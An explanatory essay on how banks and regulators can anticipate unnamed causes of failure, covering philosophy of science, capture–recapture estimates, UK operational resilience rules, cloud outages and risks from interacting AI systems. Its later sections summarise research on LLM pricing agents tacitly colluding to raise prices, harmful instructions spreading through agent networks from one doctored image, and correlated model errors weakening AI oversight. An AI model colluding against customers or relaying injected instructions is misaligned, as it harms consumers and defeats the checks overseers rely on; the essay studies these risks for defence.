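Van Fraassen's argument shows that the truth might be missing from the list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists often do miss it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he claims that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory while failing to conceive of a radically different one that fitted the evidence just as well. For example, the evidence available when Aristotle's mechanics was dominant also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have unconceived alternatives too, meaning possible explanations or causes that nobody has yet thought of.

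His most detailed evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. Darwin proposed that parts of the body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and form the corresponding parts of the offspring. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* argues that Darwin missed the possibility of a common cause, in which parent and child resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped both. The idea seems simple now, so the example is more worrying for anyone who expects to notice missing possibilities. Analysts can make a similar mistake when they see mortgage securities and an insurer weaken together, assume that one is harming the other, and never look for a common cause.

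Stanford also examines the theories of Francis Galton and August Weismann. Neither man considered that cells with the same genes might regulate the activity of those genes differently. Votsis objects that three theories are too small a sample to support conclusions about the whole history of science, though he accepts that one book can cover only so much.

It is also unclear how similar bankers are to scientists. Stanford grants that everyday reasoning by elimination usually works, because people can think of the relevant possibilities. Much of a bank's work is closer to this everyday reasoning than to fundamental physics. Its loan officers know most of the reasons a shop might stop repaying its loan. They have less reason to be confident about a market where the lenders, products and software have all changed within a few years.

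Stanford's critics mostly accept that unconceived alternatives exist but disagree about how much they matter. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, argues that scientists can still trust the parts of a theory that rest on detailed causal knowledge, especially knowledge that lets them manipulate things. Early theorists had quite different ideas of the electron, but all believed it had a negative charge. That belief survived changes in theory because experimenters could use the charge to produce predictable effects.

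The reply suggests that the steps closest to the failure are the parts of a bank's scenario most likely to remain correct. The bank may be wrong about why its lenders would leave, but it can know that it can raise only £10 billion in a day and that it fails if they demand more than that. It will often understand these steps best, and they still hold when somebody thinks of another reason for the lenders to leave.

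P. D. Magnus (2006) argued in *What's new about the new induction?* that Stanford's historical argument repeats familiar philosophical puzzles. Magnus (2010) later found more value in it in *Inductions, Red Herrings, and the Best Explanation*, because unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does. He concluded that they justify doubt about some theories but not about most of science. This leaves open which theories, or which lists of causes, deserve the doubt.

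### When finding nothing is good evidence

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, offers a way to approach that problem. Let p be the share of theories of some kind that have no equally well-supported rival. Let s be the chance that scientists would have found a rival if there was one. If they have found none, the probability that none exists is

1/(1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1))

In Dellsén's example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9, which gives about 71%. Finding no rival is therefore fairly good evidence that none exists, even though most theories of this kind have rivals, because the scientists would probably have found one if it existed.

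A bank can use the same formula. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its list includes every important cause, and a second team looks for missing ones and finds none. If the team had a 90% chance of finding a missing cause when the list was incomplete, the bank can now be 71% confident that the list is complete. If that chance was only 30%, the bank can be 26% confident, which is little more than the 20% it started with.

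Dellsén names four things that affect s, but doesn't try to calculate it for real theories. Rivals are harder to find in domains that are complicated or unlike everyday experience, and in communities that resist new approaches. They are easier to find when more scientists with better skills are looking, and when they have had more time to look.

By these standards, a bank has better reason to trust its list of ordinary loan risks, which thousands of people have studied for generations, than its list of risks for an AI fraud detector installed last spring. A board that dismisses unfamiliar scenarios as implausible also reduces s, so its failure to find new causes is weak evidence that none exist.

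### Defences against causes without names

Some philosophers think it reasonable to believe a successful theory until somebody produces a serious rival. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher puts the challenge as "give us a rival explanation". A board member who refuses to spend money until the analysts name a cause is making much the same demand. The demand makes more sense in science, because scientists would have little left to believe if they suspended belief in every theory that might have an unknown rival, whereas a bank can often protect itself without knowing what the threat is.

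If the hypothetical bank increased the cash it could raise in a day from £10 billion to £25 billion, it could repay £20 billion to its lenders whether they withdrew their money because of a rival's collapse, a false rumour or something nobody had thought of. Similarly, the buffers that LDI funds now hold absorb a rise in yields whatever caused it, and UK regulators' impact tolerances apply whatever the cause of a disruption.

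A missing cause therefore does harm only if it also gets past the defences, so the bank can tolerate many gaps in its list. This makes its task easier than the scientist's in one way. The task is harder in another way, because a scientist usually wants the one true explanation, while a bank would have to find every dangerous cause to be sure that its defences were enough.

The extra cash also doesn't help if the lenders want £30 billion, or if a computer fault stops the bank from sending payments. The second problem is easier to overlook because the bank still has the cash. So once the bank has a broad defence, it should run a second backward search that starts from "we had £25 billion and could not use it". This search is narrower than one that starts from "why did the bank fail?", and it concentrates on the causes that the defence would miss.

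Broad defences also cost money. If the bank pays one percentage point more to borrow the additional £15 billion than it earns on the cash, it loses £150 million a year. Naming causes is still useful because it may reveal cheaper protection, such as a second payment system, and because nobody can afford a large buffer against everything.

### Estimating how many causes a search missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then making a second catch and counting how many of those fish have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists of causes.

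Suppose that Team A names 20 causes of a failure, Team B names 15 without seeing Team A's list, and 10 causes appear on both lists. Team B has found half of Team A's causes. If it has also found half of all the causes there are, there must be 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 causes, so the estimate is that they missed five.

The estimate is rough, even if the teams worked independently and every cause was equally easy to find. Chance alone could make the true total anything from 25 to the high thirties. The result also depends heavily on what counts as the same cause. Team A might write "a rival fails" and Team B "nobody will lend to banks like ours", and a reviewer has to decide whether they match. If two such decisions go the other way, the estimate changes a lot:

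| Causes on both lists | Estimated total | Causes named | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |

Reviewers should settle the rules for matching before they see the lists. They should also remove causes that could not happen, since the method would otherwise count them.

A more serious problem is that both teams have probably read the same reports and lived through the same crises. Suppose that there are really 60 causes, of which 15 are familiar to everyone in banking. Each team names most of the familiar ones and only a few of the others. If the teams choose independently within each group, the expected results are:

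| | Causes that exist | Team A names | Team B names | Both name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15 | 12 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 45 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 10.1 |

The totals are almost the same as in the first example, so the formula still gives about 30 causes, which would mean the teams missed five. They actually missed 35, nearly all of them unfamiliar. The large overlap comes from the familiar causes, so it is almost no help in estimating how many unfamiliar ones there are.

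The opposite error can occur if the teams divide up the work. If one looks mainly at computers and the other at markets, they may have only two causes in common, and the formula would give a total of 150. Giving both teams the same question is a fairly easy way to avoid this.

More teams help. If *t* teams search separately, *a* causes appear on exactly one list and *b* causes on exactly two, a common estimate of the minimum number missed is

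((t − 1)/t) × a²/(2b)

If five teams list causes, and 12 causes appear on only one list and six on exactly two, the formula gives a minimum of 9.6 causes that no team listed. It gives a minimum instead of a total because it allows for some causes being harder to find than others. This minimum can be far too low. For the two teams above, it is 5.6, but the real number is 35.

None of these formulas can count causes that no team had any chance of naming. If there were another hundred such causes, the teams' lists would still produce the same estimate. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop looking, although a high one is still a good reason to continue.

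Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read the same document or program. In trials where researchers knew the true number of defects, the estimates tended to be too low, particularly with only a few inspectors. Banks should expect larger errors. A software defect is already in the document, so someone may find it later and correct the count, but a cause of bank failure may never occur. Inspectors also have the whole document, while workshop participants may be considering only part of the system.

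### Testing the defences on the second list

Two separate lists also let a bank test its defences without knowing the total number of causes. A bank usually designs its defences with its listed causes in mind, so the share of those causes that the defences stop overstates how well they would work against unlisted ones. The bank could instead design its defences from Team A's list alone and then check them against the causes that only Team B named.

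Suppose the defences stop 18 of the 20 causes that Team A named, but only two of the five that Team B named and Team A missed. For causes that neither team named, the 40% success rate is probably a better guide than the 90% rate. Five causes are too few for a precise estimate, and the unnamed causes may be stranger than Team B's. Still, the bank would have learned that its defences depend heavily on having guessed the cause correctly.

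The details of the three failures may be more useful than the percentage. If all three cut off the same payment system, the bank has found a weakness that other, unidentified causes could also trigger.

### Language models as another team

A language model could easily produce another list, or fifty. How much they add depends on how far they repeat one another and what people have already written. The basketball forecasts that Reber and colleagues studied did not merely repeat one another, since even the ninth raised new questions.

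But questions about a basketball game are mostly variations on well-known themes, and a model can produce many variations without reaching an unfamiliar cause. The models' training text may also overlap more than the reading of any two human teams, since developers train them on much of the same public text. If two models list the same 20 causes, that may only mean those causes are common in the training text.

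For the same reason, a capture–recapture estimate based only on models' lists is likely to be too low. Comparing a model's list with one from the bank's staff, who know about unpublished contracts, faults and workarounds, would be more informative. The model has read about causes well known in aviation or electricity supply that the staff may miss.

A bank can also give separate runs of a model different internal documents, such as supplier contracts in one and the treasury's emergency plans in another. A later run could look for elements that the resulting accounts share, such as a backup supplier. This may be a good way to find interactions, but the bank should not apply capture–recapture to the separate lists, because dividing the documents makes the overlap artificially small.

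Past crises are a poor test of what a model can find. The training data of a model built after 2022 probably includes many accounts of the gilt crisis, so the model could describe the spiral without working it out. The bank's own unpublished near misses are a better test. For each one, a reviewer could collect what the bank knew the day before, remove any mention of what went wrong, and ask a model and a group of staff who don't know the story to name possible causes of the outcome.

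If a team names the real cause in six of ten near misses, 0.6 is a rough estimate of Dellsén's s for that team. This estimate will probably be too high for causes that nobody has thought of, because someone at the bank eventually worked out what caused each near miss.

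## Testing against a limit on disruption, whatever its cause

A firm that cannot name every cause of a disruption can still decide how long its customers can manage without a service, and practise restoring it within that time. UK regulators have required banks, insurers and payment firms to do this since 31 March 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, developed the rules with the PRA and the Bank of England. The main texts are the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/21 and the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021). Firms had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their limits.

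### From an important service to a timed recovery

A firm has to do five things:

1. List its important business services, which are services to outsiders whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. "Mortgages" is too broad, but checking a mortgage account online is a single service.
2. Set an impact tolerance for each service. This always includes a length of time, and it can also include a number or value of transactions.
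3. Map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, including those at suppliers.
4. Assume that something on the map has stopped working, and test whether the service returns in time.
5. Fix the weaknesses, and have the board approve a written self-assessment.

To set a tolerance, the PRA suggests that a firm imagine the service has stopped and keep lengthening the outage until it becomes dangerous. If five days without the service would threaten the UK's financial stability, the tolerance has to be shorter than five days. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption when they do this. The tolerance also has to hold at the busiest times.

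### Two hours on payday

The FCA illustrates the rules with an invented company, Firm A, that runs electronic wallets. Firm A processes about 3 million transactions a day, a quarter of them for UK users. Some customers have no other way to reach the money in their wallets, so the firm sets a tolerance of two hours.

UK users therefore make 750,000 payments a day, or 31,250 an hour on average. Suppose that Firm A adds a second limit of 100,000 interrupted UK payments, and that on payday the rate triples to 93,750 an hour:

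| | Average hour | Payday peak |
|---|---|---|
| Payments interrupted after two hours | 62,500 | 187,500 |
| Time until 100,000 payments are interrupted | 3 hours 12 minutes | 64 minutes |

On an ordinary day the firm reaches the time limit first, but on payday it reaches the volume limit first.

Suppose the firm tests its backup system. Staff take 15 minutes to notice the problem, 20 to get a manager's permission to switch and 45 to start the backup, so the outage lasts 80 minutes. At the average rate, it interrupts about 42,000 payments and the firm passes. On payday it interrupts 125,000, and the firm fails even though the service is back well within two hours. If the engineer on duty can switch without permission, the outage lasts 60 minutes and interrupts 93,750 payments on payday, which is just inside the limit.

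Nothing in this calculation depends on why the main system stopped.

Restoring the system may not be enough. Another of the FCA's invented companies, an insurance intermediary, finds in a test that it has too few call handlers for the claims that pile up during an outage. It also finds that its call centre supplier depends on an overseas subcontractor that cannot restore the systems within the two-day tolerance.

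### How this differs from a reverse stress test

Both methods start from an outcome, but in a resilience test the firm removes something the service needs and times the recovery, rather than looking for events that would cause the outcome. For example, it can remove a data centre without deciding whether a fire, a flood or a faulty update disabled it.

Testing against a limit on how many resources are lost, rather than against each possible cause, makes the search much smaller, because the number of possible causes has no limit. If a map lists 12 resources, there are 12 ways to lose one of them, 66 ways to lose two and 220 ways to lose three. A computer can check all 298 combinations if somebody has recorded which resources can replace which.

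The PRA wants firms to include tests that they expect to fail, and suggests making a test harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. A firm that keeps doing this until it exceeds its limit on disruption is running a small reverse stress test. The result resembles the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, except that it consists of lost resources instead of the causes of those losses.

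The two methods also define failure differently. A bank can stay solvent and keep its lenders' confidence while its customers are unable to pay their rent. Such a bank has exceeded its impact tolerance but has not failed by the standard of its reverse stress test. The resilience rules therefore cover some of the harm to others that a firm's own reverse stress test leaves out.

Testing still depends on plausibility, however, because firms have to stay within their tolerances only in "severe but plausible" scenarios. A board can therefore still dismiss an unfamiliar combination of losses as implausible. The PRA reduces this problem by telling firms not to spend too much time on how likely each incident is.

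### The case for leaving the cause open

People often have to act before they know what has gone wrong. PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* reports a Bank of England official's description of an early-morning call from the head of a payments firm. In the official's account, the firm's critical systems are down and nobody there knows yet whether the cause is a cyberattack, extreme weather or something else. A plan that begins with a diagnosis is of little use to the firm, which needs a plan for working without those systems that it can start at once.

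The FCA accepts that firms cannot predict some situations and so cannot test for them, but it expects a firm that has rehearsed many kinds of disruption to cope better with one it never considered.

The coronavirus pandemic provided some evidence for this. The FCA found that firms that had already mapped their important services were in a much stronger position, partly because they could identify their key workers more quickly. They did not need to have predicted a pandemic for the maps to be useful. But firms that made maps before the rules required them were probably better organised in other ways too, so the maps may explain only part of their advantage.

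The ECB has also tested recovery without asking how the disruption began. It gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and a cyberattack had damaged the databases of their core systems, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*. The banks therefore could not answer that their defences would have kept the attacker out.

### Where the cause still matters

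A recovery plan, like the hypothetical bank's extra cash, does not help if the cause of the disruption also disables the plan. Firm A's backup protects it from a fire at the main data centre, but not from a faulty update that reaches both sites. If the cause is a virus, starting the backup may spread it. The FCA says a firm that resumes an infected service has not stayed within its tolerance.

The test scenarios can also be too familiar. The PRA suggests basing them on past incidents and near misses, at the firm or elsewhere. The FCA lists five kinds to consider: damaged data, missing staff or buildings, a supplier's failure, trouble at other firms in the market, and the loss of technology. These are broad enough to cover many unknown causes, but a firm that tests them one at a time won't see what happens when two occur together.

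Maps have a similar weakness, because staff can only record dependencies they know about or can discover. The FCA expects firms to trace vulnerabilities to their suppliers and beyond. However, its third fictional company, an asset manager, lacks a complete view of its dependencies and still considers its mapping sufficient. AI may make mapping harder. Insurance Business' *PRA 2026 priorities* quotes a commentator who sees "a lack of awareness at board level" about where firms use AI. If she is right, some maps probably omit those uses.

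Each firm also sets its own tolerances and tests its own plans. Suppose eight payment firms, each with a two-hour limit on disruption, rent computers from the same cloud company and have contracts with the same backup supplier. The supplier can start two firms at a time and needs an hour for each pair. Each firm tests its plan alone and passes because it is running again after an hour. When the cloud company fails, the last two firms wait four hours and four of the eight miss the limit, even though every test was done correctly. The PRA tells firms to consider how their own services might fail together, but no firm can see the other seven firms' contracts.

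### When the service runs but the decisions are wrong

Suppose Firm A uses an AI system to block fraudulent payments. It normally blocks 0.2% of genuine UK payments by mistake, or 1,500 a day. After an update it blocks 2%, or 15,000 a day. Every server is working and 98% of genuine payments go through, so a monitor that only checks whether the service is running would not detect the problem. The firm would take almost a week to reach its limit of 100,000 interrupted payments, although many affected customers would have been without their money for much longer than two hours.

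The rules cover this in principle. The PRA says that a service that keeps running without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance, and that carrying on can do more harm than stopping. In practice, it is obvious when to start timing the disruption if a server stops, but a model may make bad decisions for days before anyone realises.

The FCA's list of scenarios includes damaged data, but an AI system can make wrong decisions from correct data. To test for this, Firm A would need a limit on wrong decisions as well as on time. It could phone a random sample of customers whose payments it has blocked and ask whether the payments were genuine. It would also need a different kind of backup, because restarting the same model brings back the same mistakes. The previous version or a simple set of rules might work, if somebody has checked that it can still handle the volume.

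### Three outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

A firm that had only practised losing its main site could have passed its test and still lost both sites in the CrowdStrike outage, if the computers at both ran CrowdStrike's software. A firm that used a reverse stress test to ask what could stop the main system and the backup together would have had a fair chance of finding the danger, since security software is one of the few things that firms install on almost every machine. A resilience test that simulated the loss of every Windows computer would have exposed the same weakness without anyone suspecting CrowdStrike. Both tests depend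 on someone choosing to consider a loss that large.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 was an interaction failure. Two copies of an automated program were updating the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia. One was delayed and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left the service with no address. Customers could use the database again after about three hours, but by then other systems were overloaded, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Some UK banks, including Lloyds, also had problems.

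No bank could have described that sequence in a reverse stress test, because no bank knew how those programs worked. But a bank could have tested the loss of everything AWS runs in Virginia without knowing the cause, and learned whether it could meet a two-hour limit. Its recovery plan would still have needed an accurate map of the services it depended on. Some of Amazon's worldwide features relied on Virginia, so a firm with all its computers in London might have wrongly assumed that it was safe.

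On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from ChatGPT. A database change had more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's machine-learning system used to detect bots. The software that read the file crashed because the file was now too large for it. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours and the rest after almost six.

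Nothing was wrong with the AI model behind ChatGPT. Many people couldn't reach its rival Claude either, so a firm whose staff used one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both. A map of only the firm's direct suppliers would have shown two independent companies.

Hindsight makes the right scenarios easier to pick here, as it did with the gilt crisis. Before these outages, a firm would have had to pick all Windows computers, one American region and one traffic company from a long list of candidates. But that list is still much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong inside those candidates.

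### What supervisors have found since the deadline

The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), which came out a year after the deadline, describes good progress. Firms had bought standby data centres and backups that nobody can alter, and some had run tests jointly with their suppliers. The FCA named the 2025 outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as scenarios firms should be considering. However, it recognised that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances in some scenarios, particularly after a severe cyberattack or a large outage at a supplier, which are two of the main situations the rules exist for.

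According to the law firm Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), some maps concentrated too much on computers, and incomplete mapping of suppliers made weaknesses harder to find. Some firms claimed that they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this properly. The FCA wondered how their boards could have approved such a statement. A firm that had tried to break its own plans, as the PRA expects, would surely have found a scenario that did.

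The PRA reached similar conclusions about banks and building societies. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, Gerken and Wallis (2026) told chief executives to improve their testing. They warned that firms increasingly rely on a few suppliers, and on those suppliers' own suppliers. They also told firms to do their own tests where possible rather than rely only on suppliers' assurances. This is sensible, but a medium-sized bank can't shut down part of Amazon's systems to test the effects.

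The range of plausible disruptions is also changing. Liz Oakes noted in a May 2026 speech that the National Cyber Security Centre reported more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 the year before. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that the Bank of England now thinks advanced AI has increased the risk from cyber and operational weaknesses, and that firms may have less time to fix them. If so, firms will have to install security updates faster, with less time to check them first, which could make another outage like the one CrowdStrike caused more likely.

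### The Bank of England's cyber stress tests

The Bank also tests many firms against the same disruption. Its Financial Policy Committee has set its own tolerance for the whole system, under which payments should arrive by the end of the day they are due.

*Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker, helped by an insider, changes payee details at two firms at once. The firms discover this outside business hours. As with Firm A's fraud detector, the danger comes from a system that still runs but does the wrong thing. Participation in the test was voluntary, and the Bank did not pass or fail participants.

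The Committee changed its tolerance because of the results. The test supported its earlier suspicion that rushing to pay by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than paying late. It also suggested that firms might sometimes be unable to recover before a third party did. The revised tolerance allows for both situations, so a limit that was meant to apply whatever the cause now has exceptions for certain causes. After a simple power cut, a firm should hurry to pay, but if its records are corrupted, it should first make sure that it knows whom to pay.

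The test also showed why firms need ways to limit harm while a service is down, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts. These help customers whatever has stopped their payments. Breeden and Mackinnon told firms to check how much the systems they plan to fall back on can handle. Limited capacity in such systems was the problem that the eight payment firms had.

Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) explain in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* that firms in the 2024 test modelled a suspected cyberattack on the settlement of transactions. The scenario had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. According to FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, participants were good at modelling scenarios but did not fully understand the Committee's tolerance, or how a disruption could turn into financial instability. Regulation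 Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that some large payments between institutions may be too complex to move to another provider, so firms may have no substitute.

When one institution may be infected, it is prudent for each of the others to disconnect from it. If they all do so, the institution can no longer make or receive payments, even if its problem is only suspected. This collective disconnection resembles the hoarding of cash in 2008, and a firm that tests only its own recovery is unlikely to see it. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* also says that firms need to understand disconnection better, so that they can keep connections where the risk allows.

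The Bank launched its next test in April 2026, under the new name CORST. The test covers the failure of a cloud company and other suppliers, and the Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. Companies that the Bank does not regulate can take part as observers and advisers.

### Suppliers that everyone depends on

No bank can make a cloud company more reliable for the whole sector, so the UK now supervises some suppliers directly. The Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that firms' growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023. The first four "critical third parties" came under supervision on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They are the companies through which Amazon,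 Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services to UK firms.

These suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and tell regulators and customers promptly about major incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements, including their backup plans. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) explains that supervision covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and that the Treasury can add any number of suppliers.

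Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, as FIN.'s *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) notes. In April 2026, the committee criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia" in not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Treasury has since designated cloud providers, but none of the four designated companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can examine some AI services indirectly, because banks often rent models through the big cloud companies. A bank that buys directly from a developer has to judge the developer's reliability without that indirect supervision.

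The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, similarly provides for tests of firms' systems and direct oversight of critical technology suppliers. In November 2025, the EU's financial authorities named 19 such suppliers, including the largest cloud companies. The FCA says UK regulators have agreed to share information about suppliers covered by both regimes.

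DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The UK will introduce its own reporting rules for incidents and third parties on 18 March 2027, according to the software company SureCloud. A regulator could use those reports to count how many firms expect to rely on the same backup supplier on the same day.

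## Failures among interacting AI systems and whether a backward search would have found them

A regulator can learn from a register of suppliers that eight firms rent the same AI model, but not what happens when the eight copies deal with one another or with other companies' models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Hammond and colleagues also warned that developers tested AI systems one at a time, although they would soon be interacting.

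### Different models, similar mistakes

A bank that uses a second model to check the first relies on the two rarely being wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In a second set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance.

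Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as they become more capable. A bank that upgrades both of its models may therefore see fewer mistakes, but the second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

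Asking more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

Correlation also reduces the value of averaging forecasts. If n equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

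n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By this formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

A bank that measures the correlation between every pair of models can still misjudge how often they all fail together. Suppose three fraud detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, and each pair has 20 misses in common. These figures are consistent with all three detectors missing the same 20 payments, but also with there being no payment that all three miss.

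Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of these shared failures may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

Using different models still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. However, it argues that having different vendors is weak evidence that models fail independently, and that users have to measure independence again whenever a vendor updates a model.

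### Agents that read one another's output

When one agent works from another's output, small errors can accumulate. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite reduced the score by the same proportion, the first would have lowered it only to about 90%, which someone testing a single rewrite might have accepted. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones probably lose less each time.

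Harmful instructions can spread in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image spread them through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for example, reaching a million takes 20 steps.

Most failures in teams of agents are less dramatic. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular systems and identified 14 types of failure. The main groups were poor design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. In an earlier version of the study, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts examined five systems on 150 tasks. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix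 the problems.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have. Analysts with only a diagram can therefore use the list to suggest causes, but they have to run the system to learn which are most likely.

A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), reports that its broad categories stopped changing fairly quickly as the researchers examined more data. This is a mildly encouraging sign that a complete list of causes is possible, but broad categories can include very different failures, and the data did not cover the full range of real-world systems.

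### Unplanned connections, speed and updates

Agents can also create connections that their designers never intended. If 1,200 agents run on separate virtual computers, a map of planned connections would show none between them. The agents form 719,400 pairs, too many to examine one by one, but analysts can list the places where one agent can write and another can read. An agent can leave a message for another only in such a place, and there may be only a few of them.

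A group of AI agents can form and agree on a plan in hours, so a management action that needs a committee's approval may come too late.

An update can change how a model interacts with others without making it look much worse when tested alone. In the earlier loop of blocked and resent payments, an update that raised k from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the number of payments blocked by the same initial mistake, from 5,000 to 10,000. Every firm that rents the model may receive the update on the same day, so a reverse stress test from the month before may no longer describe the system.

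### A procedure for looking back

One way to judge whether a backward search would have found such failures is to apply the same procedure to several known cases:

1. Choose a cut-off date and state the failure in words that someone could have used then.
2. List only what people had documented by that date.
3. Work backward from the failure and note which step, if any, reaches the cause. It might be a workshop question, a fault tree, a calculation or a comparison of several firms' plans.
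4. Decide whether the difficulty was a missing component, an overlooked combination or an unexpected reaction.

Three of the four cases below come from experiments or simulations, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen in practice.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Two sellers who have never communicated can both end up charging well above the competitive price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) produced this failure in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by having two AI agents set prices for competing firms. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents could communicate only through their prices and were not told that their rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

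Small changes in the instructions had large effects on prices and profits. Agents told that a lower price could increase sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When the instructions instead repeated that long-term profit mattered, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. The researchers then rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agents set higher prices, which is good evidence that this reasoning was part of the cause. An August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

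The first version dates from January 2024, so the cut-off is the end of 2023. By then, economists and lawyers had warned for years that pricing software might keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simpler learning programs could learn to keep prices high, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

Workshop participants would probably have found the cause by asking why neither seller cuts its price. Anyone who has worked in retail could answer that the other seller would cut its price too. The case therefore involves an unexpected reaction, though by 2023 specialists had good reason to expect it. Participants would have been much less likely to foresee that one harmless-looking sentence could change prices so much. The researchers learned this by running the agents.

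The sellers would have had no reason to hold this workshop, because their profits rose. High prices are a failure for customers, so a search would have to start from a boundary that includes customers. A competition authority might choose that boundary, but a firm testing its own survival would not.

Two identical agents may also be unusually likely to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high, but that differences between agents generally weakened the effect. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it; the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

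### Applicants whom every employer rejects

In this failure, a suitable applicant cannot get an interview anywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated it with 60 real résumés and 20 models. Each employer used a model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, an applicant's chance of missing every interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each employer picked one of the models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

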